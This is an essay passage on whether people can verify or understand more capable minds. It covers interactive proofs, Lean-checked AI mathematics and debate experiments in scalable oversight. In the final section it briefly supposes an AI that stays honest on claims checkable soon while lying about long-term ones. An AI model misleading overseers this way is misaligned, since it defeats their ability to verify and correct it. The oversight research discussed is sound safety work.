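People often face one of these limits without the others. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries never match. A child can understand the claim, but a computer had to check nearly 2,000 cases, too many for anyone to check by hand. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain about 70 years before John Vane discovered how it works in 1971. An argument that a tax cut will make a country richer in 50 years can be easy to follow, but nobody can confirm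 its conclusion this year.

### Concepts that a mind cannot form

The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to something if the mind's makeup prevents it from ever forming the concepts needed to understand that thing. A dog's mind is closed to calculus, for example. In "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?" (1989), McGinn argued that human minds are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. We know about consciousness only by introspection and about the brain only through our senses. McGinn thinks that neither source, nor anything we can infer from it, will ever reveal what connects consciousness to the brain. He doesn't think the connection is supernatural, and a mind built differently might find it obvious.

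Critics reply that a problem we can state isn't beyond our understanding. Daniel Dennett pointed out that monkeys don't puzzle over electrons, because they can't understand the question any more than the answer. People understand McGinn's question well enough to argue about it. This is a good reason to doubt that consciousness is as far beyond us as electrons are beyond monkeys, but it doesn't show that we'll find the answer. Asking a question often takes fewer concepts than answering it. People wondered why children resemble their parents thousands of years before anyone had the concept of a gene.

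McGinn's defenders can also say that the problems closed to us may be ones we can't even state. Nobody can test this with an example, but the history of science provides a little evidence. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own. Newton's followers had no concept of curved spacetime, and there are probably important theories today that nobody has thought of. But people did eventually think of curved spacetime, and physics students now learn about it in a term. So although this history is good evidence that some ideas are out of reach for now, it is very little evidence that any will always be.

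If people are universal explainers, as Deutsch believes, we can understand anything that can be explained. Nobody knows how to test that, but researchers can test whether people can learn concepts that a machine found first.

### Teaching chess to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess without any human games to copy, so it may use ideas that human players lack. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (a 2023 preprint, published in the journal PNAS in 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such ideas. AlphaZero turns each position into a long list of numbers, and they searched these lists for patterns that influence its choice of moves. They kept only the patterns that another AI program could learn from examples and that they judged to be new by comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones.

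Four of the world's best grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves and some of the continuations it had calculated. AlphaZero can't produce explanations in words, so the grandmasters had to work out the concepts from the examples in a limited time. All four chose better moves after studying than they had before.

Only four people took part, so some of the improvement could have come from luck or from getting used to that kind of position. Schut and colleagues also threw out every concept they couldn't teach to another program, so the experiment can't show how many of AlphaZero's other ideas a person could learn. But it suggests that people can learn at least some ideas from a machine that plays far better than they do.

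Go players seem to have done the same without researchers' help. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to grade professional players' moves over seven decades. The moves got noticeably better after programs overtook the best humans. Players also tried more previously unrecorded moves, and these tended to be good. Some of the improvement may come from memorised openings, which a player can use without knowing why they work, and the programs still beat professionals easily. So a mind can grasp at least some ideas from above its own level, though learning them doesn't raise it to that level.

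### Why checking can be easier than finding

People can often check a more capable mind's answer without knowing how that mind found it. Suppose we want two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051. We could divide 8,051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and we would succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. A better mathematician might notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), and get the answer at once. Either way, someone told that the answer is 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication.

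The gap in difficulty between multiplying two primes and recovering them from their product grows quickly with the size of the primes. An ordinary computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but no published method would let it recover them in a reasonable time.

Some exact claims are much harder to check. We can confirm that someone has divided the suitcases evenly by weighing the two lorries, but if an AI says that no even division exists, we can't test that by weighing, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that would work for every pile of suitcases. We could try every division ourselves, but we asked the AI to avoid doing that.

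### Convincing a weaker checker

A checker can do much more if she can ask questions. Suppose she can't tell red from green, and a friend says that two balls that look identical to her are different colours. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend always knows. If they don't, he has to guess. The chance that he guesses right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers she can be confident that the colours differ, even though she can't see it.

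Computer scientists have found a similar method for checking enormous calculations. Suppose a powerful computer gives a total for the values of a formula over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways, so nobody can repeat the sum. The method is easier to follow with two variables. The formula *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy*, for example, has the four values 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the true total is 9.

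1. The computer claims that the total is 9. It also sends a formula for the total over both values of *y*, with *x* left open, which is 5*x* + 2.
2. The checker tries *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and gets 2 and 7. These add up to 9, as they should.
3. She picks a random number for *x*, say 10. The computer's formula gives 52.
4. She puts *x* = 10 into the original formula and adds the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1. She gets 10 + 42 = 52, which matches.

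If the computer had claimed a total of 11, it would have needed a different straight line to pass step 2, such as 5*x* + 3. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false line gives the wrong value for every *x* except possibly one. If the checker chooses *x* at random from a million numbers, the false line has at most a one in a million chance of passing the check.

With more variables, she asks the computer for a line for each remaining variable in turn, instead of doing the remaining sum herself in step 4. A false answer in one round almost always forces the computer to give another in the next, until only one value is left, which she can calculate herself. A formula with 100 variables takes 100 rounds of questions instead of 2¹⁰⁰ additions.

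In 1990 Adi Shamir extended this method to prove that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP contains the problems where questions like these can convince a checker who has only polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. Both include working out who can force a win in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A checker who could never work this out for a huge board could still become almost certain that the first player can force a win from a given position, without learning a winning strategy.

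The theorem is a strong argument that a weak mind can check a strong one. But it applies only to exact claims, where fixed rules determine whether the claim is true and the checker can apply them herself in the last step. Most claims about what will happen in the world are not like this. If an AI says that a reform will make people happier, for example, there is no formula she can check by setting *x* to 10.

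### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that came mostly from an unreleased AI model, which left mathematicians with many exact claims to check. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

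With a Lean proof, people can confirm a theorem without understanding why it is true. They still have to read the theorem and its definitions to make sure that the computer has proved what they think it has, but this is much less work than reading the argument. The arguments for ten results that OpenAI published in August took up most of a 249-page document, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

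The results without Lean proofs are less certain. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that all three came from a group without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. On 29 November, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (Infobae, 2026) still put the share with Lean proofs at about 42%.

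Understanding the manuscripts is taking longer than confirming them. Infobae also mentions a mathematician who couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). At two weeks each, checking the 719 remaining manuscripts would take one expert about 28 years. The model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing for each result. An independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI called the release the start of a process and said people still needed time to understand the work (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026)).

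A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof that people are trying to understand. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The false proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. Astra found the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a correct proof. Lean accepted it, but someone who took this as a check of the original argument would have been misled.

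Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in the solution OpenAI announced in September to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. For one estimate, the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five and reaches its result by a different calculation. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs.

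Sometimes people can't check a proof because they don't have it. In late October OpenAI said its model had solved part of another famous problem, about Yang-Mills theory in physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI has kept it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Hindustan Times quotes the committee as saying its members "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before they release it.

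So the objection mostly fails for exact claims, as long as the checkers can see the proof and it is written in a form a computer can check. People can then be more confident that a theorem is true than that they understand why. That is enough for an engineer who only wants to use the theorem, but not for a mathematician who hoped to learn from the proof.

### Judging a debate between stronger minds

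For less exact questions, people could have two AI systems argue for opposite answers and let a weaker judge decide. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 and showed that, with perfect debaters, it could in theory settle the same problems as Shamir's method. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, since each debater can point to the step where the other goes wrong. In practice, a debater might make an argument so complicated that an honest opponent can't find the mistake.

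*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people and several AI models as judges. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In the comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for either the true statement or the false one.

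| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| People, debate, then a related question | 51% | 58% |
| People, weighted vote after a debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate helped human judges, but a single adviser did not help them. Still, 58% is a modest result, since guessing would be right half the time. The people in the first row started below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but chance could easily explain that improvement. Results for AI judges were mixed, with a statistically significant gain for GPT-5.2 and a loss for Claude Sonnet 4 that could have been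 due to chance.

Other experiments have found conditions under which debate does help AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming problems or ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and another criticise its solutions, while a weaker model judged whether they were right. In three of five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100. In one of these pairings, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, while the stronger model solved 62.5%. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Nearly all the improvement came from a single round of criticism rather than from further argument.

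The best format may depend on how weak the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did about 6% better when the two AIs worked through their disagreements step by step than when they debated, while stronger judges did slightly worse. AI judges can also be more accurate than human ones. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated people of various backgrounds were right about COVID-19 claims 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

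Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research by Engels and others that compared four ways of overseeing a stronger AI. Debate did best, but all four worked less well as the gap in ability grew. This is worrying because people would most need such methods when the gap was large. All these experiments are also limited to questions that somebody can already answer, because researchers need to know the right answers to score the judges.

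### When the result takes decades to appear

Suppose an AI recommends a new way of teaching children to read and predicts that it will raise their incomes 40 years later. Teachers may understand every concept and step in its reasoning, but they can't confirm the prediction until the children are middle-aged. Even then, they can't estimate what the children would have earned without the new method unless the schools ran a trial in which only some children were taught with it.

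They can check parts of it much sooner, by looking for mistakes in the data and seeing whether children read better after a year. They can also look at how the AI's earlier predictions turned out, since people can judge results without being able to foresee the moves behind them. But a good record over one year is weak evidence about 40 years. An AI that wanted to mislead people could also be honest about everything they could check soon and lie about the rest.

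Low intelligence is only part of the problem, because the AI can't see the children's future either. If that future depends mostly on chance or chaos, there may be no hidden consequence for the AI to know. The objection is strongest when the AI can work out what will happen but people can't tell whether it has. People would then have to decide how far to trust it, and could reasonably insist on starting with plans they can reverse.

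Checking the predicted effect also doesn't rule out other effects. In the late 1950s, doctors began giving thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness. It worked, as doctors could confirm by asking their patients, but it also caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. Nobody had tested for those. Similarly, a Lean proof confirms only the theorem somebody wrote down, and a trial of a reading method measures only the effects somebody thought of. A more capable AI might know about side effects that would never occur to the people checking its plan. They could ask it for a list and check each item, but they couldn't be sure the list was complete.
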